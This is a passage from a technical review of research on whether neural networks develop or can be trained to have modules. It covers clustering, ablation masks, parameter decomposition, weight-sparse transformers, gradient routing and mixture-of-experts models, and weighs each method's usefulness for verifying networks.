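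| **Selection for ease of later change** | Absent. The loss measures performance on the current examples. |

Unlike a connection cost, weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which does not favour separation. For example, two neurons could take one input each, or each could take a mixture of both inputs that a later layer separates. Both arrangements can have the same sum of squared weights.

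| Penalty | Separate: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Mixed: (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum of squares (L2)** | 2 | 2 |
| **Sum of absolute values (L1)** | 2 | 2.83 |
| **Sum of square roots (L0.5)** | 2 | 3.36 |

The L2 penalty is the same for both arrangements, while the other two make mixing more expensive.

How a system changes its weights may also matter. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, evolution produced modules on modular goals when mutations multiplied connection strengths by random numbers, but not when mutations added random numbers. Multiplying a number near zero leaves it near zero, so weak connections stay weak. Gradient descent adds to each weight, so its basic step lacks this tendency. Clune and colleagues mention an older experiment in which a learning algorithm produced more modules when it also had to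 keep connections short, but other researchers could not reproduce the result with different learning algorithms.

These conditions allow two opposite predictions about large networks. The first is that any good learner will develop modules if its data has separable structure, because handling separate things separately works better. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether this is why brains are modular, and points out that brains alone cannot settle the question because they also need to save energy. Networks on a computer don't have that need, and the paper cites simple recurrent networks that were trained on several tasks and had some neurons that were active during only one. *Position* (2026), a paper on generating network weights with AI, also concludes that gradient descent produces hidden modules, but adds that their boundaries are not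 local in the raw weights.

The second prediction is that training will not favor a modular network over a tangled one with the same loss, because it selects only for lower loss. The modular network may do better on unfamiliar inputs, but gradient descent cannot respond to an advantage that never shows up in the training data, just as natural selection has trouble responding to one that appears many generations later.

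### Varying the conditions in trained networks

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used gradient descent to train a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to apply a different function to each of four independent numbers. The task is completely separable because no number helps in computing the function of another, yet ordinary training produced a network that mixed all four in the hidden layers and separated them again at the end.

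The researchers then added random noise to the neurons' activations during training. Noise of constant size made no difference. They showed that in a network with one hidden layer, such noise is equivalent to an L2 penalty, which mixing does not change. When the noise grew with the activation, the network separated into four clusters, one for each number. Stronger noise gave clearer modules but a higher loss on test data.

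Some ordinary training includes noise of this kind. Dropout, a common training technique that sets random activations to zero, disturbs strong activations more than weak ones. However, developers of large language models often leave it out.

The modules also needed a number of examples that grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. If ten examples were enough to cover one input, covering every combination of four inputs would take 10,000, and ten inputs would take 10 billion. Networks that started out modular generalised well beyond their training data, so modularity was an advantage even though ordinary training did not produce it.

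In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) varied the penalty on weights instead. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to compute five functions of two binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). To find which weights mattered for each function, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each output changed. They also computed a score that rises as the important weights become more specific to one function.

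In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a strong L1 penalty. L0.5 and L1 both produced compact groups of weights that could each perform their own function when the researchers disabled the rest. L2 produced larger, less specialised groups that performed worse. The first layer remained largely shared under every penalty, which makes sense because all five functions use the same two numbers.

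Shi and colleagues then joined some of these groups in new ways without retraining, feeding the output of the addition group, along with a, into the multiplication group to compute a(a + b). At the two strongest penalties they report for this test, the combination was at least as accurate on that function as the full network. This is good evidence that the groups were reusable parts, but the researchers provided the interface by assigning each function its own outputs before training and converting those outputs back into binary digits before passing them on. The separation was also incomplete. In versions that gave extra weight to b·a or to a(a + b) during training, each group's accuracy relative to the full network was only about 0.16 to 0.19 higher on its own function than on the other four.

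*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found that raising connection costs in networks trained by reinforcement learning produced separate modules for horizontal and vertical navigation, but that performance collapsed once the costs passed a certain point.

### What the experiments decide

The first prediction is wrong in its simplest form, because separable structure alone was not enough to produce modules. The five XOR problems and the four independent functions were completely separable, but networks learned or evolved non-modular solutions to both. Variety in the data can help, as the alternating goals did.

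In these experiments, the second prediction holds when performance is the only pressure, but training responds to boundaries once something also discourages mixing. Noise that grew with activation had this effect even without an explicit penalty on connections. In a large language model, interference between features in superposition might have a similar effect, because it grows with the activity of the other features. Nobody has shown that this interference is strong enough to create modules.

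The networks in these experiments were also very small. Clune and colleagues' networks for the eight-pixel task had at most 14 hidden neurons and Shi and colleagues' had 900, while Qwen3-8B has hundreds of thousands. Scores based on connections between individual neurons can also miss modules that occupy separate subspaces. Only tests on large models can show whether either problem changes the result.

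Even where a connection cost produced modules, it did not enforce encapsulation, because it permits any link that improves performance by more than the penalty for that link. A proof that relied on the boundary between modules would still have to check the links that crossed it.

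## Looking for modules in trained networks

If ordinary training produces modules, researchers should be able to find them in trained networks. A verifier could use such a module only if someone could write its contract, including a limit on what else in the network it can affect.

Most methods for finding modules in trained networks test for a weaker kind of modularity than software verification requires. They rely on ablation, removing or zeroing a part to see what the network can no longer do. If removing part A harms only task A and removing part B harms only task B, the result is a double dissociation. Neuroscientists treat this as the best evidence that two brain functions are separate.

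In software, a double dissociation would show much less than a contract guarantees. Deleting a program's search routine might stop only searches, and deleting its payment routine might stop only payments. Both deletions could have these effects even if the payment routine occasionally overwrote an entry in the sorted list that the search routine uses.

### Clustering the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the edge between two neurons is the size of the weight that connects them, ignoring its sign. The researchers divided the neurons into 12 clusters and scored the division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

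n-cut = Σᵢ (weight crossing the boundary of cluster i) / (total weight at the neurons of cluster i)

A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. When all edges have equal strength, each cluster's term in the n-cut is 1 minus its score in modularization quality, the measure used to recover software architecture.

Before training, networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, which means that on average about 86% of the connection weight at a cluster's neurons led out of the cluster. Training usually lowered the n-cut, but this could happen just because training makes some weights much larger than others. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout or pruning (deleting the smallest weights) were often more clusterable than all 50. Large image classifiers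 trained by other researchers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

The result depended on the data. In an earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, only one was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The paper described the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

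These comparisons are good evidence that training arranges weights in a way that would not arise by chance. But the method only lists the neurons in each cluster and doesn't show what the cluster does, and a good deal of weight still connects neurons in different clusters.

### Learning which weights a task needs

Two computations can also pass through the same neurons while using different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for modules among individual weights, starting from a function that they had chosen:

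1. Train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, so that the remaining subnetwork can still perform the chosen function. A penalty on each weight kept makes the subnetwork small.
3. Test the subnetwork on the network's other functions.
4. Invert the mask, which deletes the subnetwork and keeps everything else, and test again.

In one experiment, a network had to compute both a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. An efficient solution would send both pairs of numbers through the same adder. These are the average results for an ordinary layered network:

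| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those found for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those found for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those found for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those found for c + d | 92% | 21% |

A guess would be right 1% of the time. The network had evidently learned addition twice, in two nearly independent sets of weights. The separation was even cleaner in an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps.

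Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing an adder is hard to learn because the network would have to route both pairs of numbers to it and send the answers to different places. The weights that move data also transform it, so numbers arriving by different routes tend to reach the adder in different forms. When they instead trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the functions were.

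This duplication weakens one reason for expecting modules, the hypothesis that networks generalise by sharing computation between cases. It would also make proofs longer, because each copy of the adder would need its own. But these small networks had plenty of room for a second copy. When Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks in another experiment, the tasks began to share weights substantially only when free weights ran out. A large language model has far more to store, so it may share more.

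A subnetwork can also handle an unexpected range of inputs. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. They then learned a mask from examples in which "jump" appeared only alone. The mask deleted almost half of the LSTM's output weights for the jumping move, even though "jump twice" follows the same rule as "walk twice". The network seems to have used some weights only for particular combinations of words. If so, a contract stating that one part handles "twice" for every verb would be false.

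Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied the method to tasks whose parts the network is never asked to perform separately. In one task, an image classifier saw four images, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it, and had to pick the fourth. The researchers looked for one subnetwork that detected "inside" and another that detected "touching". They ran similar tests on a small language model, using rules of grammar. Removing a subnetwork generally hurt performance on its own part of the task more than on the other part, although some results were mixed. Language models that started from pretrained weights showed this pattern more reliably than those trained from scratch.

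Lepori and colleagues repeated the search in networks with random weights and could still use masks to find subnetworks that detected one property and ignored the other. Finding such a subnetwork is therefore not evidence that training produced a module, because choosing which of several million weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. The ablation results distinguished trained networks from random ones in most cases, but three of the main results were not significantly different from random. Ablation is also a less demanding comparison, because an untrained network has little ability to lose.

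The sizes of the subnetworks differed greatly even between networks trained on the same task. The "inside" detector took up about 12% of the searched weights in one network and less than 1% in another. An engineer therefore could not expect to reuse a contract, or even a map of the parts, after retraining.

### One module per class

An obvious way to divide a classifier is into modules that each recognise one class. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) describes how to make such modules from a trained image network. The method records which neurons are active on images of one class and removes the rest. The resulting module accepts every image because it has lost the neurons that recognised other classes, so the method restores some of them using a few images from each of those classes. With 200 classes, for example, it might use 1,000 images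 of the chosen class and five from each of the other 199. Finally, it reduces the module's outputs to "yes" and "no".

*Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) tested modules like these on ten classes. For each class, half of the test images came from that class and half from the other nine. Modules were right about 97–98% of the time on their own class and about 44% on any other. The paper interprets this as successful separation, because each module can classify only one class.

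However, any good detector would score about 44% on the wrong class. A perfect detector of class 0, tested on class 1, would wrongly reject every image of class 1, which make up half the test. In the other half, it would wrongly accept only the images of class 0, which are one ninth of that half. Its accuracy would be 50% × 8/9 = 44.4%. Ten complete copies of the original network, each reporting on a different class, would get almost the same scores, so the test shows only that the modules recognise their classes, not that the network computes the classes separately.

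### Agreement near the decision boundary

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a definition that excludes such copies. The definition focuses on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. Two classifiers can have similar accuracy on ordinary test data and still disagree often near this boundary.

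Suppose a network F is divided into one component per class, and the component with the highest score determines the answer. Let Sᵢ be the set of neurons that component i uses. F is decomposable if:

- **Agreement:** for inputs within a distance τ of the boundary, the components together disagree with F with probability at most ε.
- **Limited overlap:** for every two components, |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ.
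- **Smaller parts:** every component uses at most a share 1 − η of the original neurons.

Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3. Because nobody can compute the boundary of a large network exactly, their test approximates it:

1. Make one component per class from the full network.
2. Alter inputs until their predicted class changes, then repeatedly halve the distance between the original and altered versions to get close to the boundary.
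3. Using these inputs and ordinary data, learn a mask for each component that removes about half of its neurons or channels. The remaining weights stay frozen.
4. Compare the components' joint answer with the original network's on the 20% of samples where the network's top two scores are closest.

They tried this on the language model BERT-small with two tasks, classifying encyclopedia entries by category (DBPedia-14) and classifying news stories by topic (AG News). They also compared their masks with Wanda, an existing pruning method.

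| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| AG News, learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda (single weights) | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |

Wanda preserved the answers almost perfectly by keeping nearly the same subnetwork for every class, which shows why the definition needs a limit on overlap. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10 in every configuration because their components either overlapped too much or disagreed too often with the original network.

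Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers store information about different classes in separable places, while vision models spread it over shared features. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because only one of the two language tasks succeeded and both vision models used the same data set.

The overlap result is also weaker than it looks. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its neurons and together cover three quarters, so their expected overlap is about 1/3. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14 was 0.36, so the masks were about as distinct as random ones, which would easily satisfy the limit of 0.5. The successful test does show that half of the neurons can be enough for each class, and that the halves need not be the same.

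This method's one advantage for a verifier is that components cannot disturb one another, because each runs as a separate network and only the final comparison of scores connects them. But the guarantee is an average, and an untested input may be among the 5% where the answers differ. One of the 14 components disagreed with the original network about its own class on 51% of boundary samples, and the other components' scores compensated in the joint answer. A proof that used each component's contract separately could not rely on such compensation. The paper's introduction says that decomposition makes verification more scalable, but its discussion leaves testing the method's usefulness for verification to future work.

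### Directions instead of neurons

All these methods assign whole neurons or weights to a module, but a module might instead occupy a set of directions in the space of activations. Suppose a network uses a number u for one task and a number v for another. If one neuron stores u + v and a second stores u − v, removing either neuron damages both tasks. But adding the two activations gives 2u, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2v, so u and v are separate in a rotated coordinate system.

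Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before it:

- **Unit-level:** the two functions use different neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** the functions use different subspaces after a rotation, as in the example above.
- **Linear:** the functions use different subspaces after any invertible linear transformation, within a limit on how much it may stretch some directions relative to others. If the neurons stored u and u + v, separating the numbers would require this level.

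At each level, the researchers train a transformation that splits the activations into a subspace for task A, a subspace for task B and a residual. They then remove each subspace while the network runs. The double-dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. Negative results count as zero.

In one experiment, networks reported either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, and were right about 87% of the time. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered accuracy to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The intended drops were 36 and 31 points, and the unintended drops were 4 and 3. These averages give an index of about 0.28. The index could hardly have exceeded 0.37, because guessing is right half the time.

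The main experiment used recurrent networks, which apply the same 256 neurons repeatedly over time. Saha and colleagues trained them on 11 tasks from neuroscience and compared two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the usual rule that replaces a neuron's total input with zero when it is negative. Others used tanh, which maps every total to a value between −1 and 1.

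| Type of neuron | Unit-level | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A researcher who looked only at individual neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks had no modules for these tasks, which is strong evidence that tests on neurons can miss separate functions. The flexible transformations probably did not create the separation themselves. In the motion and colour experiment, random transformations with the same amounts of stretching gave an index of about 0.001, and transformations trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01. For pairs of tasks that share computation, the index never rose above about 0.05.

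Tasks still shared parts of the network even where the index was high. When Saha and colleagues removed the residual in the motion and colour networks, accuracy on both tasks fell to about 72%. A proof about either task would therefore also have to include the residual.

Saha and colleagues used pretrained vision and language models to separate the content of images from their style, and the meaning of sentences from their grammar, into different subspaces. They then checked which examples were close together in each subspace. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. When they could only reassign neurons, the ratio was 1.1.

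This kind of test, called retrieval, shows where information is but not whether the model uses it. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a standard method found single directions that predicted the strength of motion and colour well, yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest behavioural tests as a next step for the pretrained models.

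Their controls also left out a network with random weights, which might partly separate content from style without any training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for dictionary learning. They extracted features from trained language models and from versions with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers measured how well each description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

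Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a structure that a random network may largely preserve. A high score for readable features is therefore weak evidence of learned modules unless a random network scores much lower. However, they found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

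Even a perfect double dissociation between two subspaces would not bound their side effects. Removing a subspace tests the network only with that subspace set to zero, and neurons can combine the two subspaces at the next step. For example, a neuron might compute tanh(u + v), where u comes from one subspace and v from the other. When v is 0, raising u from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.76. When v is 3, the same change raises it by only 0.004. A contract for the part that uses u would therefore have to state what values v may take.

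### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for parts without starting from a list of tasks. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, only a few of which should matter on any given input. In recent versions, each component reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. Here is a small example:

```
[3  1]     [2  2]     [ 1  -1]
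[1  3]  =  [2  2]  +  [-1   1]
```

On the input (1, 1), the left component gives (4, 4), the same as the full matrix, and the right component gives (0, 0), so the right one is unnecessary for that input. On the input (1, −1), only the right component is needed. A matrix can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, and parameter decomposition searches for one that needs few components per input.

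The safety lab Apollo Research introduced an early version, APD, in 2025. It largely recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, but required a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale. It trains a second function to predict each component's importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each component by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A component with importance 0 can therefore take any strength from zero to full, while one with importance 1 stays unchanged.

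Components are scaled by random amounts because deleting them together can hide their effects. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both might appear unimportant. Scaling them by different random amounts changes the output, which shows that it depends on each.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers and found components in GPT-2-small related to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, including its attention layers, which dictionary learning had handled poorly. They reported that the model's 24 weight matrices could be split into as many as 38,912 components, but only about 10,000 were ever important.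 On average, the model needed 205 of those 10,000, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) is the largest application of parameter decomposition so far, covering GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B is more than 100 times the size of the model that Braun and colleagues decomposed. For the two larger models, the paper used 36,864 components, with an average of 32 active at a time. A five-layer transformer, trained for the purpose, predicted which components mattered in these two models.

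Each of these components reads one direction and writes one direction, which is a much narrower interface than a cluster of neurons has, so a contract for a single component would be easy to write. A larger mechanism is harder to describe, because *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* finds components only within individual layers, and researchers would still have to group those that work together across layers.

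A verifier would also need proof that the components left out do not matter, and random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose the output changes only when 20 particular components are all below a tenth of their full strength. If each strength is a random number between 0 and 1, a test has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of drawing such a combination. Braun and colleagues therefore added an adversary that searches for harmful combinations. When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that this seemed "pretty important" for identifying the components that mattered, and that it cast some doubt on subnetworks found in other ways.

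An adversary can show that a claimed subnetwork is incomplete, but if it finds no harmful combination, the ones it did not try could still be harmful. The claim also covers only one input at a time. To turn the 205 components into a part with a contract, researchers would have to describe a set of inputs on which the same components are enough, then prove a limit on how much the remaining 9,800 or so could change the output.

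## Training networks to have modules

Researchers use parameter decomposition to find parts in a trained network. Developers can instead choose some of the parts before training and constrain the network to use them. A programmer who designs a module decides where a function is located, what may pass between it and other code, and what it must guarantee. The constraints researchers have tried on networks often determine where a function is located and sometimes limit what passes between parts, but they do not specify what each part must guarantee.

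### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept began at 100% and usually shrank over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, typically allowing only a quarter of them to be nonzero at once.

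They then measured how much of a model each of 20 simple tasks needed, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned a mask that deleted as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They froze deleted nodes at their average activation and counted the nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes. In models with similar pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models.

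The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. When the researchers deleted the circuits they had found and kept the rest of the network, performance on the tasks collapsed.

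A zero weight blocks a direct connection on every input, so a proof can use that fact. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string-closing circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, whereas a single early neuron in Qwen3-8B can feed hundreds of thousands of later ones. The separation is incomplete because normalizing the residual stream still links all its channels. The designers also did not choose where the string-closing function would sit and had to search for it after training.

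Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank its circuits and lowered its loss. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described doing so as a challenge in November 2026.

Because large sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use small ones to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether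 a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The tests show that some signals carry over, but not that the dense model performs the tasks by the same steps as the sparse model.

### Whether the small circuits are real

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search could also find a circuit for a nonsensical task, which was to complete a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

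Some circuits also behaved differently from the model they came from. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. The circuits had apparently been choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person.

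Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. The experiments also set deleted nodes to zero. Drori thinks freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the simplest task would have had about 100 nodes.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled weights from the MLP layers instead of choosing tasks. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule for when that weight mattered. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance, while keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply could restore at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one from Drori reliably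 passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is better evidence that sparse training itself helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short explanation.

It is less clear whether sparse and dense models solve problems in the same way. Sheng and Fu trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer on simple logic proofs (*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, 2026). The two versions seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but far fewer when the researchers broke ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance. Bridges might reduce this problem by training the sparse model to match the dense one.

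### Limiting how many neurons are active

Developers can also restrict activations more severely and leave the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only the eight most active could pass on a signal at each token. A language model given short descriptions of the neurons correctly predicted whether they would fire 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 additional examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons assigned the correct next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model assigned it.

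This design guarantees that at most 40 neurons write to the residual stream at each token, which limits how much interference from superposition a proof has to allow for. However, any neuron may be one of them, and each can write to the whole stream, so the limit does not separate one function from another.

### Choosing which data changes which weights

Gradient routing lets a developer decide where a network learns something. In its simplest form, it adds a mask m to the usual training step:

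w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

For each training example, the mask m is 1 for the weights that the example may change and 0 for the others. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) applied such masks to the gradients passing through chosen activations. One experiment trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. The researchers let gradients from images of 0–4 pass through only one half of the numbers and gradients from images of 5–9 through only the other half, and added a penalty on large values. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

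The method can work even when labels are incomplete. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in a language model's residual stream, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number. They call this effect absorption. Once one part of a network has learned something useful, it reduces the error on related examples, which leaves less error to train other parts to do the same thing.

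Absorption depends on the parts working together during training. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with one that sends each labelled subject through a separate block of neurons. When some examples had no label, the general block in this second method learned the unwanted subject from them, so deleting the specialist block did not remove it. Stricter separation therefore made it harder to control where the knowledge ended up.

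Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Different articles received different treatment:

| Articles | Reserved part while reading them | Weights they could change |
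|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as another subject | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

Training the model on some articles with the reserved part turned off taught the rest of the model to work without it. After training, the researchers deleted the reserved part. The model was then worse at biology than models that were equally good at other subjects but had been trained without the biology articles. It needed 350 steps of further training to recover its knowledge of biology, compared with 50 for a model from which a standard method had removed that knowledge after training.

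In another experiment, they tried to confine Spanish to one part of a model that also learned English. Although 144 million tokens of the Spanish training text were unlabeled, the model with that part removed was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights. The figure is also an average, so it cannot show that a particular dangerous fact is absent.

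### Rewarding clustered weights

Filan and colleagues looked for clusters in trained networks and also tried to produce them. They added a term to the loss that rewarded clustered weights and, separately, started training from weights that were already clustered. Both methods made simple layered networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

A loss like this needs a safeguard, because training can sometimes lower it without changing what the network computes. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 from its own cluster and one outgoing weight of 1 to another cluster, so half of its connection weight crosses the boundary. If the incoming weight rises to 10 and the outgoing weight falls to 0.1, the share that crosses drops to about 1%. But if the neuron outputs max(0, total input), the other cluster still receives the same signal.

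Even with a safeguard, a reward for clustering would not forbid crossing connections, any more than the connection costs in the evolution experiments did.

### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models have boundaries by design. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. Developers use this design mainly to save computation. Each expert's function results from ordinary training, and developers don't assign experts to subjects such as law or biology, despite the name.

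Studies differ on what experts do. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that most experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the 20 passages where it had the most influence, and these descriptions usually distinguished its passages from those of other experts. They then wrote new prompts to match the descriptions of 30 experts. The matching expert was usually among the main contributors to the expected word, while prompts written for other experts did not reach it in 80% of cases.

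*RouterInterp* (2026) instead describes each expert as covering many small, unrelated kinds of text. When it divided training text by source, text from most sources reached most experts no more often than expected from the source's share of the text, which is evidence against broad subject specialists. The two findings may be compatible, because an expert's 20 strongest passages could all come from one of the kinds of text it handles.

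Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are more sceptical. They note that a router's scores are linear functions of the token's vector, so similar vectors must receive similar scores, and conclude that specialisation reflects how the model arranges its vectors, which is itself poorly understood. In deeper layers, prompts about unrelated subjects could activate nearly identical experts, although the choice of experts diverged once the model began to write. They also cite Qiu and others (2025), who found that forcing models to use all experts equally within small batches of text removed the differences in expert use between subjects.

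Experts still specialise by meaning to some extent. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found neurons linked to particular subjects inside experts that handle several subjects. Words common to all subjects partly explained why subjects shared experts, but experts' preferences for certain subjects largely remained even on those words. In models that also process images, *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) found that objects with related meanings tended to share experts even when they looked different. Overall, the evidence suggests that experts specialise in narrow patterns more than in broad subjects, and that one expert often handles several patterns.

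The router gives a verifier something like a precondition. If only one expert runs at a time, expert i runs only when rᵢ·h ≥ rⱼ·h for every other expert j, where h is the token's vector and rᵢ is the router's weight vector for expert i. A proof about expert i can ignore vectors that fail this condition. But the condition concerns directions in the residual stream rather than anything a person would recognise in the text, and the router doesn't limit what the expert can write to the stream.

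Developers can also assign the experts' subjects themselves. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes using gradient masks to move hazardous knowledge into particular experts of an existing model, so that developers can remove those experts. During this training, the model cannot use those experts to process ordinary text, and training on hazardous text cannot change the other experts.

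### What the constraints cost

There are two reasons to doubt that imposed modules would survive in a large, capable model: they may make it worse, and training may find ways around them. The costs vary enormously:

| Constraint | Reported cost | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Most weights zero | 100–1,000 times the compute for similar capability | Small models of Python code |
| Eight active neurons per layer | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss | A five-layer model of children's stories |
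| Selective gradient masking | 5–6% more compute | A model with 254 million weights |
| Reward for clustered weights | Little accuracy lost | Simple layered networks |
| Mixture of experts | Saves compute | Large language models |

The compute-intensive method is also the only one that removes most direct connections. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the compute needed for training a "terrible cost". Much of it comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but think that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

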